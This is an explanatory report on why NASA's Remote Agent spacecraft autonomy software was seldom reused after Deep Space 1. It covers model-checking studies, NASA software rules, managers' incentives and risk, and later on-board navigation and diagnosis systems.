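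The argument is sound under certain conditions. Suppose verifying an engine once costs $2 million and checking each mission's model costs $1 million (the figures are invented). The total is $3 million for a single mission, or $1.4 million per mission if five share the engine. However many missions share it, the cost per mission never falls below the $1 million for checking the model.

The saving therefore depends on how many missions use the engine and how much of the total cost goes to it. For the planner, the engine may have accounted for less of the cost than the model, since less than 10% of the planner's problem reports concerned the engine and about 45% concerned the model. This comparison is only suggestive, because the team aimed its tests at the models and checked the engines as a side effect.

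For the checking to carry over, the engine must also stay the same. Bernard and colleagues observed that code is likely to be robust if it has run unchanged for years with many different models, but their own engines were about to lose that advantage. Even unchanged code can misbehave on a new computer. Most of the late problems with Lisp came from moving it to the operating system that Deep Space 1 used. In 2000, the argument applied to a future in which several missions had settled on one stable engine.

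### What model checking found in the executive

The best example of verifying an engine is a study of the executive done in April and May 1997, early in its development. Havelund, Lowry and Penix, who published the work as *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (2001), used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified version of a system. Model checkers are particularly useful for software with several threads, because testers cannot control the order in which the threads run. Testing may never trigger a fault that needs an unlikely order, but a model checker will reach it if the simplified version includes it.

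The researchers examined the part of the executive that prevented tasks from interfering with each other. If one task needed the camera on, it placed a lock on that condition so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background program called a daemon watched for locked conditions that failed anyway. The researchers specified two requirements:

- A task must release all its locks before it ends.
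- If a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must stop.

They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model and used SPIN to search it for violations, which led them to five errors. One broke the first requirement because a task could end with a lock still in place if the daemon interrupted it while it was releasing the lock. Three broke the second requirement. The last was harmless and only made some code run twice. Remote Agent's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors.

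One of the five errors was that the daemon could miss a change that occurred just before it went to sleep. The same mistake in another part of the executive caused the deadlock in flight two years later. The researchers had recommended the correct remedy in 1997, but programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended, and nobody extended the study to cover it. The researchers' task was to evaluate the method, and they did not have the resources to check the whole executive.

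Even within one program, then, carefully checking one part did not rule out errors in another. The fix could have carried over if the programmers had applied it everywhere, but the evidence covered only the code the researchers had modelled.

After the deadlock, a larger group at Ames set out to find the error without help from Remote Agent's team. On Friday 21 May 1999, some members began reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which the others modeled. By Sunday morning, Java PathFinder, which translates programs into SPIN's language, had revealed the deadlock.

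This was impressive, but it does not show that a model checker could have found the error by searching the whole program without human help. The group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. Its members also recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search, and they used the model checker to confirm an error that human readers already suspected.

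The first study also required mostly human effort. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and verifying it took one week, while each SPIN search took at most 20 seconds. The researchers relied on judgement to simplify the code and did not prove that their version preserved every error, so they may have missed some.

### What NASA's rules demand now

NASA's current software rules, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), are in force until March 2027. Safety-critical or mission-critical software must start in a known safe state and be able to return the system to one. It must also check its inputs and outputs, handle errors, and respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard. No single software event may trigger an identified hazard.

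Safety-critical software must meet two further requirements. The first limits the number of independent paths through each component. The second requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program starts an engine only if the camera is off and the spacecraft is pointing the right way. Testing this decision takes three tests: one with both conditions met, one with only the camera condition failing, and one with only the pointing condition failing. The rules require this for every such decision in the code, unless the responsible authorities approve an exception.

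This is a good way to find untested logic in a reasoning engine, but it does little to check a domain model, because the same engine code runs whether the model is right or wrong. Tests could exercise every decision in a planner's code and still miss the combination of engine start, turn and picture session that makes the planner run out of time.

The rules encourage projects to share software, but a project that reuses a component must test it for its intended use to the same level as a new one. It must also test any data or rules sent to the spacecraft that affect how the software behaves, and these seem to include a domain model. A mission can therefore save the cost of writing an engine, and perhaps of designing its tests, but it cannot skip testing because the engine worked before. This limits the savings that Bernard and colleagues hoped for, although rerunning existing tests costs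 much less than inventing new ones.

### Proofs, monitors and staged tests

One way to lower these costs is to prove an engine correct once and then leave it unchanged. Testing can't provide the same assurance. Chien cites an estimate that even the space shuttle's heavily checked flight software had about one remaining error for every 10,000 lines. Some missions have since used model checking, including Curiosity, the Mars rover, for which engineers used SPIN to look for timing errors in critical software. But in Chien's 2022 survey of autonomy in flight, most formal checking consisted of running static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes.

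Chien gives several reasons why proof had not spread further. Someone has to write a precise description of what the software should do, and that description may be wrong. Space missions involve geometry, time and limited resources such as power, which are hard to express together in a form suited to proof. The number of cases can be too large to search, and few people have the expertise to do the work. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs may ease the shortage of experts, but people still have to decide whether the description is right. For Remote Agent, proof would have helped most against errors like the deadlock, and much less against a poor model of the spacecraft.

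Engineers can also accept that the complex software may fail, and limit the harm if it does. A simple monitor watches the spacecraft, and if the complex software is about to break a set limit, the monitor overrides it or hands control to a trusted backup. Engineers must then verify the monitor and the backup to the highest standard, which is much easier because both are small.

Remote Agent benefited from an early form of this arrangement. Because fault protection could shut it down, the team reasoned that it could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending a bad command. Engineers tested the risk of overuse with a script that deliberately used up those resources. To guard against bad commands, they checked the commands from the expected scenarios against the flight rules, and specialists in each subsystem reviewed them.

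A monitor protects the spacecraft better than it protects the mission. If the planner fails during a quiet cruise, switching to the backup does little harm. If it fails during a flyby and the backup is safe mode, the spacecraft survives but misses the observations it was sent to make. Some functions are also easier to set limits on than others. A monitor can check whether the solar panels still face the Sun, but it would be hard to build one that detects when a plan makes poor use of the next two days.

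Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, combine monitors in flight with a series of tests on the ground. They are mainly concerned with neural networks, for which formal proof remains impractical in complex spacecraft control. Their tests become more realistic, and generally more expensive, at each stage:

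1. A simple simulation allows many cheap runs and exposes basic weaknesses.
2. A more detailed simulation, checked against data from real spacecraft, adds effects such as the limits of the motors.
3. The software runs on the flight processor, connected to the simulation.
4. Real sensors and motors replace some of the simulated ones.
5. Robots, drones or platforms floating on air imitate the spacecraft's motion in a laboratory.
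6. The software flies in space.

The software must meet set criteria before it moves to the next stage. Remote Agent's team had worked through a similar range of testbeds, so the emphasis on closed-loop testing is newer than the sequence of stages. In a closed loop, each action affects what the software observes next. Engineers often test spacecraft software with recorded data instead, which can show whether a program runs properly on its processor but not where its decisions would lead.

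Hobbs and colleagues took a neural network that controls a spacecraft's orientation through this process to a test in orbit. Controlling orientation is a much narrower job than running a spacecraft. Researchers often start with it because it is simpler to learn and safer to test than controlling where the spacecraft goes. The hardware tests also did not yet include deliberate sensor or motor faults, which would matter a great deal for software meant to handle failures.

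Hobbs and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a "trust gap", in which people distrust autonomous systems that have had too little testing and are therefore unwilling to test them further. Staged tests can narrow the gap by finding errors before they become expensive, but the final stage still requires a flight.

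## Who bears the risk of flying new software

On a NASA mission, the project manager largely decides whether to provide the spacecraft for that first flight, and answers for safety, cost, schedule and the mission's success, according to Lehman's slides *From Concept to Cosmos*. Lehman managed Deep Space 1's development. If new software destroys a manager's only spacecraft, everyone will know who approved the software. If the software works, much of the saving comes years later, when the operations team is smaller, or goes to other missions.

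Suppose, using invented figures, that a planner costs its first mission $5 million and adds a 1% chance of losing a $300 million spacecraft, an expected loss of $3 million. It saves that mission $4 million in operations and would save each of five later missions $3 million. The first mission bears $8 million in cost and risk for a $4 million benefit, so its manager should refuse. NASA as a whole gains $19 million for the same $8 million, so it should want the manager to accept. But if only one later mission reuses the planner, NASA's benefit falls to $7 million and it loses money too. The agency's case therefore depends on reuse, and little of the checking done on Remote Agent carried over. It also depends on the added chance of losing the spacecraft, which nobody knew how to estimate.

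Rayman and colleagues explain that the first science missions to use a new technology take on extra cost and risk, to the detriment of their science. NASA began the New Millennium Program in 1995 to spare science missions this burden by flying risky technologies on separate missions first. Deep Space 1 was the first of these, and its managers soon found that they now bore the risk.

### What the managers of Deep Space 1 said

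*Experiences in managing a "faster, better, cheaper" deep space project* (Lehman, Livesay and colleagues, 2000) describes a project run under the philosophy of "take risk but don't fail". The project cost $152 million and employed more than 200 people at its peak. The officials who commissioned the mission initially wanted high risk to force breakthroughs, while the project team thought the risk too high for its resources. New officials later took over and grew uneasy as the launch approached, and the project went through many more reviews and much rework. It launched with more risk than they were comfortable with.

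The managers regretted how they had handled Remote Agent. They had the information they needed to cut back both Remote Agent and an advanced computer called the 3D Stack, but put off the decision for six months "for political and other reasons". Remote Agent also had no backup, so they had to scramble for replacement software. They count both mistakes among the causes of a launch delay of three and a half months and a cost overrun of 6% (roughly $9 million). By the same account, a power supply that arrived 12 months late also led directly to the launch delay. Lehman's later slides put the delay in deciding at two months, but the managers' account is probably more reliable because they wrote it within a few years of the events.

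The Remote Agent team also misunderstood what the project had promised. The project's one-page list of aims separated requirements from goals, and managers could drop a goal if development ran into trouble. The team believed Remote Agent was a requirement, but it was a goal.

Aljabri, Bernard and colleagues (1998), who had worked on the autonomy software, drew similar lessons in *Infusion of autonomy technology into space missions*. They call the software's effect on the project "a big surprise", and advise that missing features must never threaten the launch date and that the spacecraft must still accept traditional commands. They also found that autonomy changes people's roles in operations and, as a result, during development.

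NASA later published a formal lesson from the mission, *Plan Timely Implementation of Backups In Case Breakthrough Technologies Fail* (2001). It recommends preparing alternatives in advance and stopping work on a critical technology that misses its readiness deadlines. It also warns against making one new technology depend on another, as Remote Agent's planner depended on AutoNav for its list of asteroids.

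The managers thus objected that Remote Agent was late and had no fallback, not that it made bad decisions. A late camera with no substitute would have caused much the same trouble.

### Lehman's seven questions

In August 1997, five months after the project reduced Remote Agent to an experiment, the Remote Agent team asked Lehman how to persuade the manager of a future science mission to adopt it. He replied with seven questions such a manager would ask. Bernard and colleagues answered them after the flight.

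| Lehman's question, in brief | The team's answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| How does it make my life easier? | It keeps the spacecraft working through more of the mission, helps turn engineering requirements into code, and can reduce staff and antenna time. |
| Is it new? | Its three parts have long histories. Combining them was new, and Deep Space 1 showed that it could be done. |
| Why is it the best route to autonomy? | Other systems do only some of what it does. |
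| Flight software already suffers from late requirements. Won't the models make that worse? | They take a lot of early work, but late changes do less damage than in ordinary software. |
| Won't it be harder to test? | Yes, but many missions can share the cost of verifying the engines. |
| Does it help with planning operations? | Yes, because engineers have to settle goals and flight rules while they build the software. |
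| Which phases of a mission is it for? | Potentially all of them, though the planner is too slow for fast events. |

The team was candid about testing and the planner's speed. Its answer on late changes was weaker, because the burden of retesting had kept the team from making such changes to its own models.

The Remote Agent team argued that its system was the best route to autonomy by comparing it with other autonomous systems. A manager's real alternative was a command sequence and a ground team, which already worked. To justify replacing them, the Remote Agent team needed to show how much money its system would save or how much science it would add, and its answers contain no such figures.

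The answer on operations also left out how hard it was to write the experiment's goals. Bernard and colleagues call this a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. A mission that adopted the software would have needed those people, or time to train others.

None of Lehman's seven questions is directly about what happens if the software loses the spacecraft, though he may have taken that worry for granted. Most of them concern work, schedule and usefulness, and a manager could have turned Remote Agent down on those grounds without being especially afraid of it.

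### Proposals, heritage and readiness levels

Many science missions must win a competition before their spacecraft is built. Teams submit proposals under a cost limit, and reviewers judge both the science and the chance that the team can deliver it. *Space Exploration on a Budget Balances Risk and Innovation*, an article about a competition for a $425 million planetary mission, reports that teams kept risk down by relying on technology that had flown before, and that new technology could be left out as a result.

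Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, say that competition between mission proposals pushes engineers towards heritage technology even when something newer would serve the mission better. Including an on-board planner gives reviewers one more thing to question, and a proposal doesn't look unusual without one.

Flight heritage is a less reliable guide than this practice implies. NASA's *D&NF Life Cycle Cost Study Report* examined five missions from two competed programmes and found nine main causes of rising costs and delays, including optimism about how much hardware and software a mission could inherit and how ready its technology was. *Heritage and Advanced Technology Systems Engineering Lessons Learned*, by Barley, Bacskay and Newhouse, likewise reports that teams often assume inherited systems will reduce risk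 or cost. Reviewers make a mistake when they reward heritage without asking whether the old system suits the new spacecraft.

NASA also grades technologies by readiness level, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system that has worked on a real mission. The scale suits a detector well because engineers can define what it must measure, reproduce the cold and radiation of space in a laboratory, and fit much the same part to the next spacecraft. Amini and colleagues argue that the scale suits autonomy badly, because software that coordinates a whole spacecraft affects the spacecraft's design, its operations and the jobs of the people who run it. A single grade is also hard to assign when a planner combines a flight-tested engine with an untested domain model.

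How much risk a mission may take depends partly on its class. NASA sorts payloads into four classes, from A, where it tolerates the least risk, to D, where it tolerates the most. Class D small-satellite missions cost at most $150 million, SpaceNews reports. Deep Space 1 would have slightly exceeded that limit even before adjusting for inflation. Charles Norton of JPL recalled "a lot of failures" among low-cost missions in the early days, though their record has since improved significantly.

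Permission to take risks may not change how people react to a failure. Frost observed that NASA tends to be risk-averse even when it has openly accepted a higher chance of failure on a fairly cheap mission, because failure is embarrassing. If so, the manager of a class D mission has less freedom to take risks than the classification formally allows.

### Who looks after the software afterwards

After a successful demonstration, someone still has to fix the software's bugs, move it to new computers and teach people to use it. The New Millennium program existed to test technologies, and a science mission normally pays only for what it needs itself. Research funding favors new ideas. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, say that the need to publish innovative work partly determines what research software does, and that the software is unlikely to be good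 enough for flight. Software written for a particular mission has no users before that mission. No one is responsible for maintaining a finished planner until another mission wants it.

Remote Agent had prospective users. In February 2000, Bernard and colleagues listed prototypes at several NASA centres, experiments planned for the X-34 and X-37 test vehicles, and a possible role on another New Millennium mission. These were evaluations and demonstrations, so they could give the team work without anyone adopting the software for regular use.

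NASA could support shared software when it chose to. Rayman and colleagues report that Deep Space 1's operators relied heavily on a ground data system and other standard tools that JPL provided to a wide range of missions. These tools had the support of an institution that outlasted any one project.

*Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, another version of Freed's paper with Bonasso, describes an autonomous system with the same advantage. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center used software called 3T to control water-recycling equipment. In its earlier trials, each test had different users, so nobody built up lasting experience with it. From 1998 the 3T team worked within the life-support group for years. In one long test the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, almost 99% of the time. The equipment was on the ground, where engineers could reach it when something went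 wrong, but they gained a record of long use, which Freed considers perhaps the best source of trust in complex software.

### Complaints from the people who build autonomy

Amini and colleagues wrote their paper to influence the survey that sets priorities for planetary science every ten years. They name three barriers:

1. Autonomy affects the whole spacecraft, so the usual ways of developing and grading a single component do not work for it.
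2. NASA's culture and competitions allow only small advances, even when earlier ones have succeeded.
3. The parts of NASA responsible for science, technology and human exploration do not coordinate their work on autonomy.

To support the first, they write that demonstrations such as Remote Agent "do not transition to routine science mission use". That is true of Remote Agent as a whole, but they cite a 1999 paper by Remote Agent's own team, which was written too early to show what later missions did.

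The claim is also too strong as a general rule. Scientific American's *Many From One* reported that Deep Impact, a mission to strike a comet, would carry a navigation system similar to Deep Space 1's AutoNav. Planners were also considering ion engines for a mission to the asteroid Vesta and then Ceres, a trip that Rayman said conventional engines could not manage. Science missions could adopt Deep Space 1's technologies when they could not do without them. Remote Agent was mostly meant to do work that ground teams could already do, but better or more cheaply.

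The complaint about culture is old. Amini and colleagues quote a 1980 report by a NASA study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan, which called the agency's use of computer science "conservative and unimaginative" and blamed NASA for letting the aims of individual missions dictate technology. The group also predicted that autonomous mission control would cut the cost of operations to 1% of its 1975 level by 2000, which did not happen. Amini and colleagues still think the evidence supports the prediction, but a manager who remembered it might reasonably discount the next promise of savings.

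Europe had similar critics. In 2019 the European Space Agency launched OPS-SAT, a small satellite for trying out new operations software. Amini and colleagues quote a 2016 paper about it: "Time after time projects settle for reuse rather than innovation." The remark can only reflect what its author saw at the agency before the launch, though Amini and colleagues present it as experience from the mission.

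Frost divides the obstacles into functional and perceived requirements. Functional requirements are real demands on the software, which must run for long periods without help, meet deadlines with limited resources, be highly reliable and coordinate closely connected systems. Perceived requirements come from people's opinions, which may or may not match a mission's real needs. They include worries about reliability, complexity and cost, and fears of something like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

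The division helps in setting aside fears of HAL, but is much less useful for the other worries. Reliability appears on both of Frost's lists, and cost is a real concern too. Frost recognises that the worry about reliability depends partly on whether the software will save the spacecraft from enough failures to make up for those it may cause. Remote Agent's short flight could not answer that factual question.

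These witnesses mostly build autonomous systems or work closely with people who do. They know the software well but see only one side of a refusal, and none of them quotes a manager explaining one. Still, their views are not entirely partisan. Freed and colleagues call managers' distrust "easy to understand", since it is hard to inspect how such software makes decisions, and Marc Rayman, one of Deep Space 1's managers, endorsed the 2020 paper.

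### Faster, better, cheaper

Deep Space 1 flew when NASA was trying to replace a few large missions with many small ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". Rayman and colleagues explained in 1999 that with many spacecraft in flight, losing one would do relatively little harm, so NASA could take more risk with each.

Some managers took large risks. *The Mars Pathfinder Project*, a case study of the 1997 Mars lander, says the team saved space, money and time by leaving out most backup parts. Its managers admitted that for most of the spacecraft they were "one resistor, one transistor, one integrated circuit" from potential disaster, so they chose the most reliable parts available. Managers flying a planner could not do the same, because nobody could look up its failure rate or buy a better-proven version.

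In late 1999, NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars within three months. The first was Mars Climate Orbiter, on 23 September. According to Lehman's slides, a program on the ground gave thruster figures in imperial units, while the navigators' software expected metric ones. Small errors built up during the nine-month journey, and the spacecraft arrived about 170 kilometres too low. Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December as it was about to land.

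Investigators of the first loss found that reviews of the software and procedures had been inadequate. The lessons in Lehman's slides include more formal reviews, better-chosen reviewers and closer attention to unexplained problems. None of this was evidence against on-board planning in particular, because the fault was in ground software and an ordinary operations team had missed it.

The documented setbacks for autonomy came before the losses. The project demoted Remote Agent in March 1997, and the customer began to lose confidence before the launch in October 1998. The losses may have made NASA more wary of autonomy, since stricter reviews probably affected unfamiliar software most, but this is an inference. Lehman and colleagues, writing a year after the first loss, do not mention either loss, and neither do Amini and colleagues in their account of the barriers.

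### When is refusal a bias?

"Risk aversion" can describe a sensible decision or a mistaken one. Refusing new software is sensible when the spacecraft is irreplaceable, the existing method works, the benefit is modest and nobody can say how likely the software is to fail. A manager considering Remote Agent for a quiet cruise in 2000 faced all four conditions. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that NASA had run successful missions for decades without much autonomy.

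Refusing to fly new software becomes a bias when a manager counts the software's risks but ignores the risks of going without it. Amini and colleagues give the example of Dawn, a spacecraft that used ion engines to reach Ceres. Its engines failed to fire for four days, which delayed the first planned orbit by 26 days. A seven-day gap could have delayed it by about 50 days. Software that restored the spacecraft by itself might have prevented much of the delay. Dawn survived, so the example supports autonomy without showing that its managers were wrong to fly without it. The case for flying such software is stronger for a fast flyby, which offers no second chance.

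Deep Space 1's managers were cautious about relying on Remote Agent, but they were willing to try it once they could easily shut it off. Turning down a trial with strong safeguards and little at stake would have been another sign of bias.

The invented figures at the start of this section show how NASA can end up with too little autonomy even if every manager decides sensibly. In that case, telling managers to be braver would be the wrong remedy. Amini and colleagues suggest giving proposals a financial incentive to include autonomy, setting dates by which missions must use more of it, and having reviewers consider the risk of leaving new technology out. The financial incentive would pay the first user for some of the benefit to others, without requiring anyone to check the software less.

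### Trying autonomy where less is at stake

Testing new software risks less on a spacecraft that has already finished its main job. Freed and colleagues report that NASA allowed autonomy software on Earth Observing-1, a satellite in Earth orbit, only after the satellite had completed its planned mission. Amini and colleagues want every extended mission to include this kind of test. At a 2018 NASA workshop on autonomy, the team studying future telescopes recommended demonstrations on small spacecraft or equipment already in space.

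NASA has since done this on Mars, sending the Perseverance rover an on-board planner in late 2023, more than two and a half years after landing and after the rover's primary mission had ended. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). By waiting, NASA gave up some of that gain in the early years but avoided risking the most important part of the mission.

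Small satellites offer another way to fly new software. In August 2026, NASA demonstrated navigation without GPS on its Starling group of spacecraft, as reported in SatNews' *NASA Demonstrates GPS-Free Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation System on Starling Swarm* (2026). That November, SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) described Ubotica's test of a satellite that schedules its own work.

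Private operators may also have better reasons to fly new software first. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans a mission in 2027 that will receive no commands from the ground after leaving its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The company is risking its own spacecraft, but it can keep the benefit for its later missions. The incentive is stronger for the owner of a large constellation. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues that human operators will find large constellations increasingly difficult to manage. An owner with thousands of similar satellites can try new software on one, lose little if it fails, and save on all the others if it works.

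These trials are limited because a satellite near Earth tests few of the conditions of a distant flyby, and Freed warns that adding autonomy to hardware designed for manual control is slow and expensive. Freed's answer is to hand over control gradually. Operators might first let the software adjust the timing of commands, then change their order, then choose between methods, and only later decide which goals to pursue. Frost warns that this is difficult in short trials, because people who have to take over again soon afterwards may spend so long working out what the software did that they would have been better off without it.

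## Which flight-tested autonomy was used again

In 2000, Bernard and colleagues expected other projects to use Remote Agent, but none of those projects led to a second flight of the whole program. *Autonomy & Automation in Deep Space Mission Operations* (Chung, 2023) listed the missions that had flown each kind of on-board autonomy, and Deep Space 1 was the only one listed for Remote Agent. Several narrower programs had flown on three or four missions.

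### What became of the expected uses

The X-34 was an uncrewed test vehicle for reusable rockets, and engineers hoped Remote Agent would simplify its checks and operation. According to NASA, a carrier aircraft took the X-34 up three times in 1999 without releasing it, and it never flew again. NASA ended the programme in March 2001 because the projected cost of finishing it at an acceptable level of risk was well over budget. By then the planned experiment involved only Livingstone 2, a rewritten version of Remote Agent's diagnosis program. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) reports that the team completed the experiment with simulated data.

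Livingstone 2 was also due to fly on the X-37, an uncrewed spaceplane that Boeing was developing with NASA and the US Air Force. It would monitor the power system and the motors that moved the control surfaces, and report faults without acting on them. *The NASA Integrated Vehicle Health Management technology experiment for X-37* (Schwabacher, Samuels and Brownston, 2002) explains that even this modest role needed careful checking, because Livingstone 2 would share a computer with the software that managed the vehicle, and the operating system did not protect one program's memory from another. A bug in Livingstone 2 could have overwritten that software's memory and crashed it.

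Boeing set strict coding rules and required thorough testing. To comply, the team removed features such as allocating memory while the program ran. It also cut the program's use of working memory by 85% and raised its speed by about 1,600%. The new version ran through a simulated 21-day mission in real time without exceeding its memory limits. But the software wasn't ready to fly when NASA suspended the experiment for lack of funding in February 2002. Some acceptance tests had failed or had not taken place, and Boeing's engineers had not confirmed that the diagnoses were right. The Air Force later flew a version of the X-37, but NASA's experiment ended before anyone had installed the software on the vehicle.

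Deep Space Three, later called Space Technology 3 and then StarLight, was another planned New Millennium mission. JPL's *NASA selects Space Technology 3 industry partner* describes two spacecraft meant to fly in formation and test interferometry, a method of combining light from separate telescopes. NASA cancelled the flight in February 2002 and passed some of the technology to a programme for a future telescope. By 2000, Remote Agent was running on JPL's ground-based interferometry testbed, but Chung's list includes no flight that came out of that work.

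The last expected use was in a plant to make rocket propellant on Mars, either on a lander planned for 2003 or on a later mission with a crew. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used Livingstone with a simulation of such a plant. In 2003 NASA launched two rovers instead of the lander. An earlier propellant experiment was due to fly on the 2001 Mars lander, which NASA cancelled in 2000, according to MSSS's *Mars Surveyor 2001 Lander Mars Descent Imager (MARDI)*. The first equipment to make oxygen from Martian air was an experiment on the Perseverance rover in 2021.

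None of these accounts cites Remote Agent as a cause of what happened. In most cases, NASA cancelled the vehicle, changed the mission or withdrew the money before anyone had to decide whether to rely on the software. These cases are therefore poor evidence that managers rejected it.

Vehicle cancellations only partly explain why the software was rarely reused. NASA launched many other spacecraft over the next 25 years, and any of them could in principle have carried it.

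### Livingstone 2 in orbit

Livingstone flew once more in 2004, when engineers sent Livingstone 2 to Earth Observing-1, an Earth-imaging satellite, to monitor its imaging instruments and data recorder. Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004) put the cost of the one-year project at more than $500,000, compared with $8 million for Remote Agent. Livingstone 2 cost less partly because it had a much smaller job, but reuse also helped. The team already had the diagnostic engine, adapted interface software from the X-34 experiment and worked alongside autonomy software that JPL had developed for the satellite.

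The satellite's ordinary fault protection mostly compared single readings with fixed limits. Engineers could write and inspect these checks easily, but one failed power supply might set off many alarms. Livingstone 2 could determine that a camera cover had stayed shut because of a failed power supply, not a fault in the cover. It could also track several possible explanations and drop one when later readings contradicted it. It did not attempt repairs, partly because the satellite had few spare parts to switch to.

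Livingstone 2 passed 16 of its 17 planned tests with simulated faults. It ran for at least 143 days in total, while the original version ran for about 20 hours on Deep Space 1 before the deadlock. No real fault occurred in the parts Livingstone 2 was monitoring during that time, so the run could not demonstrate its value.

Livingstone 2 raised false alarms in two of its long runs. In one case the processor was so busy that Livingstone 2 received notice of a command only after it had detected the command's effect, so it diagnosed a normal change as a fault. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the longest run, of 55 days, had no false alarms, but their detailed results record this false alarm at the end of that run.

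The team wanted to expand the domain model as the satellite took on new activities. It lacked the resources to develop and test a larger model properly, so it made only minimal changes, partly to avoid "blemishing the good record". This is clear evidence that the resources needed for assurance limited the satellite's autonomy, because the team could have flown a larger model with less testing and chose not to.

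### When a mission could not do without autonomy

AutoNav, Deep Space 1's navigation program, was used for longer than Remote Agent. It could work out the spacecraft's position and plan course corrections. Nextgov's *All systems go for NASA tech* reports that AutoNav used about 250 asteroids and a catalogue of 250,000 stars, and ran with 4 megabytes of memory.

AutoNav was used for several months of the cruise, and a later equipment failure suggests that it saved work. After the star tracker failed in 1999, AutoNav could no longer control the ion engine, so people had to control it from the ground, which Rayman said took "much more intensive work". He did not quantify the extra work, and some of it was presumably due to the broken tracker.

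Nextgov overstates AutoNav's independence when it credits the system with guiding Deep Space 1 to within 15 miles (24 kilometres) of the asteroid Braille. NASA's *Report of the Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Relevance Assessment Team* (2024) says the planned transition from cruise to flyby did not take place on board, because the spacecraft had gone into safe mode.

Stardust used on-board navigation to track an asteroid and two comets as it flew past them between 2002 and 2011. The panel classes the software as low-level automation, in which the spacecraft analyses data by fixed rules and people make the decisions.

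Deep Impact gave AutoNav more authority in July 2005, when one of the mission's two spacecraft had to hit the comet Tempel 1 while the other observed. The comet's nucleus was about 7 kilometres across, and the impactor approached it at 10 kilometres per second. Amini and colleagues explain that the impactor had to correct its own course because the comet's exact size, shape and orbit could not be determined from Earth beforehand. They add that engineers could model and supervise AutoNav's decisions well enough to trust it. The mission's success depended on AutoNav, since ground control could not have guided the impactor.

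Later missions used other on-board navigation systems in much the same way. DART used one to hit an asteroid, Lucy to track an asteroid during a flyby, and OSIRIS-REx to reach its sampling site on the asteroid Bennu. According to the NASA panel, each of these missions needed on-board navigation to meet its science objectives, used it for minutes to hours, and relied on ground navigation the rest of the time.

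Short periods of use also keep the software simpler. An ordinary command sequence can start the navigation program and schedule its work for a few hours. A program that runs for months needs an executive that can react to events, and it must work closely with fault protection, so engineers have more to build and check.

The OSIRIS-REx team originally planned to rely on laser measurements, not cameras, for the descent to Bennu. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bennu turned out to be unexpectedly rocky, so the cautious team judged the laser method too risky and replaced it with an experimental one based on images.

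Terrain-relative navigation met a similar need at Mars. As a lander descends, its software compares pictures of the ground with a map made from orbit, works out its position and selects a safe landing site within reach. Perseverance used it in February 2021. The landing took about seven minutes, less time than a signal needed to reach Earth, so controllers could not have helped steer it.

The software controlled the choice of landing spot for only a small part of the mission, but a bad choice could have destroyed the rover. Its main benefit was that the rover could land in Jezero Crater, which was scientifically attractive but had cliffs and boulders that would have made it too dangerous for earlier landers. We can't tell from one safe landing how much the software improved the odds.

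### Why on-board navigation did not spread to whole missions

In August 2024 the NASA panel found that no spacecraft had demonstrated autonomous navigation across several mission phases, such as cruise, approach and entry into orbit. Deep Space 1 came closest, using it for a long period in a single phase. In *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators*, Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues (2024) likewise knew of no spacecraft that had operated with end-to-end autonomy in deep space for long stretches of its mission.

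The panel asked why AutoNav was not used more widely after its long cruise on Deep Space 1. Ground navigation had worked well for more than 50 years, and project reviewers favour methods with flight heritage. NASA also had enough antenna time for its missions when Deep Space 1 flew, so reducing contact with Earth offered less benefit. Antenna time has since become scarcer because more missions need the same antennas.

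Cost also mattered, because on-board navigation can require a camera and other equipment, and each mission must test the software for its own purposes. The panel says missions will not pay for this if ground navigation meets their needs or costs less. It recommends a demonstration flight from Earth orbit to the Moon, during which the software would make simple decisions across several phases and people would handle anything unusual.

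### When a mistake would cost little

Missions also adopted autonomy that they could have managed without. The best-measured example is AEGIS, the Mars rovers' target-selection software. Opportunity began using it in 2010, Curiosity in 2016, and Perseverance later. On Curiosity it aims ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock to find out what it is made of.

Amini and colleagues report that AEGIS hit the preferred kind of rock 93% of the time, compared with 24% for blind targeting, in which the rover points the laser in a preset direction. Blind targeting was the alternative when a rover had just reached a place that nobody on Earth had seen yet, so the comparison doesn't show that AEGIS chose better than scientists would have. If AEGIS picked a dull rock, the mission lost one measurement, and scientists could choose the next target themselves.

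Rovers also drive themselves part of the time. Their software uses pairs of images to map the ground, identifies dangerous areas and plans a path. NASA calls it AutoNav, but it is separate from the spacecraft program of the same name. It flew on Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, and then on Curiosity and Perseverance. People choose the destination, and a rover that cannot find a safe path can stop and wait for help.

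Perseverance used autonomous navigation much more heavily. Its engineers reported in 2023 that the software had evaluated the terrain for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year. Opportunity had driven only 2.4 kilometres that way in 14 years. These figures do not show how much further Perseverance drove because of the software, but the mission clearly trusted it with most of the driving.

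### Broader autonomy that stayed in use

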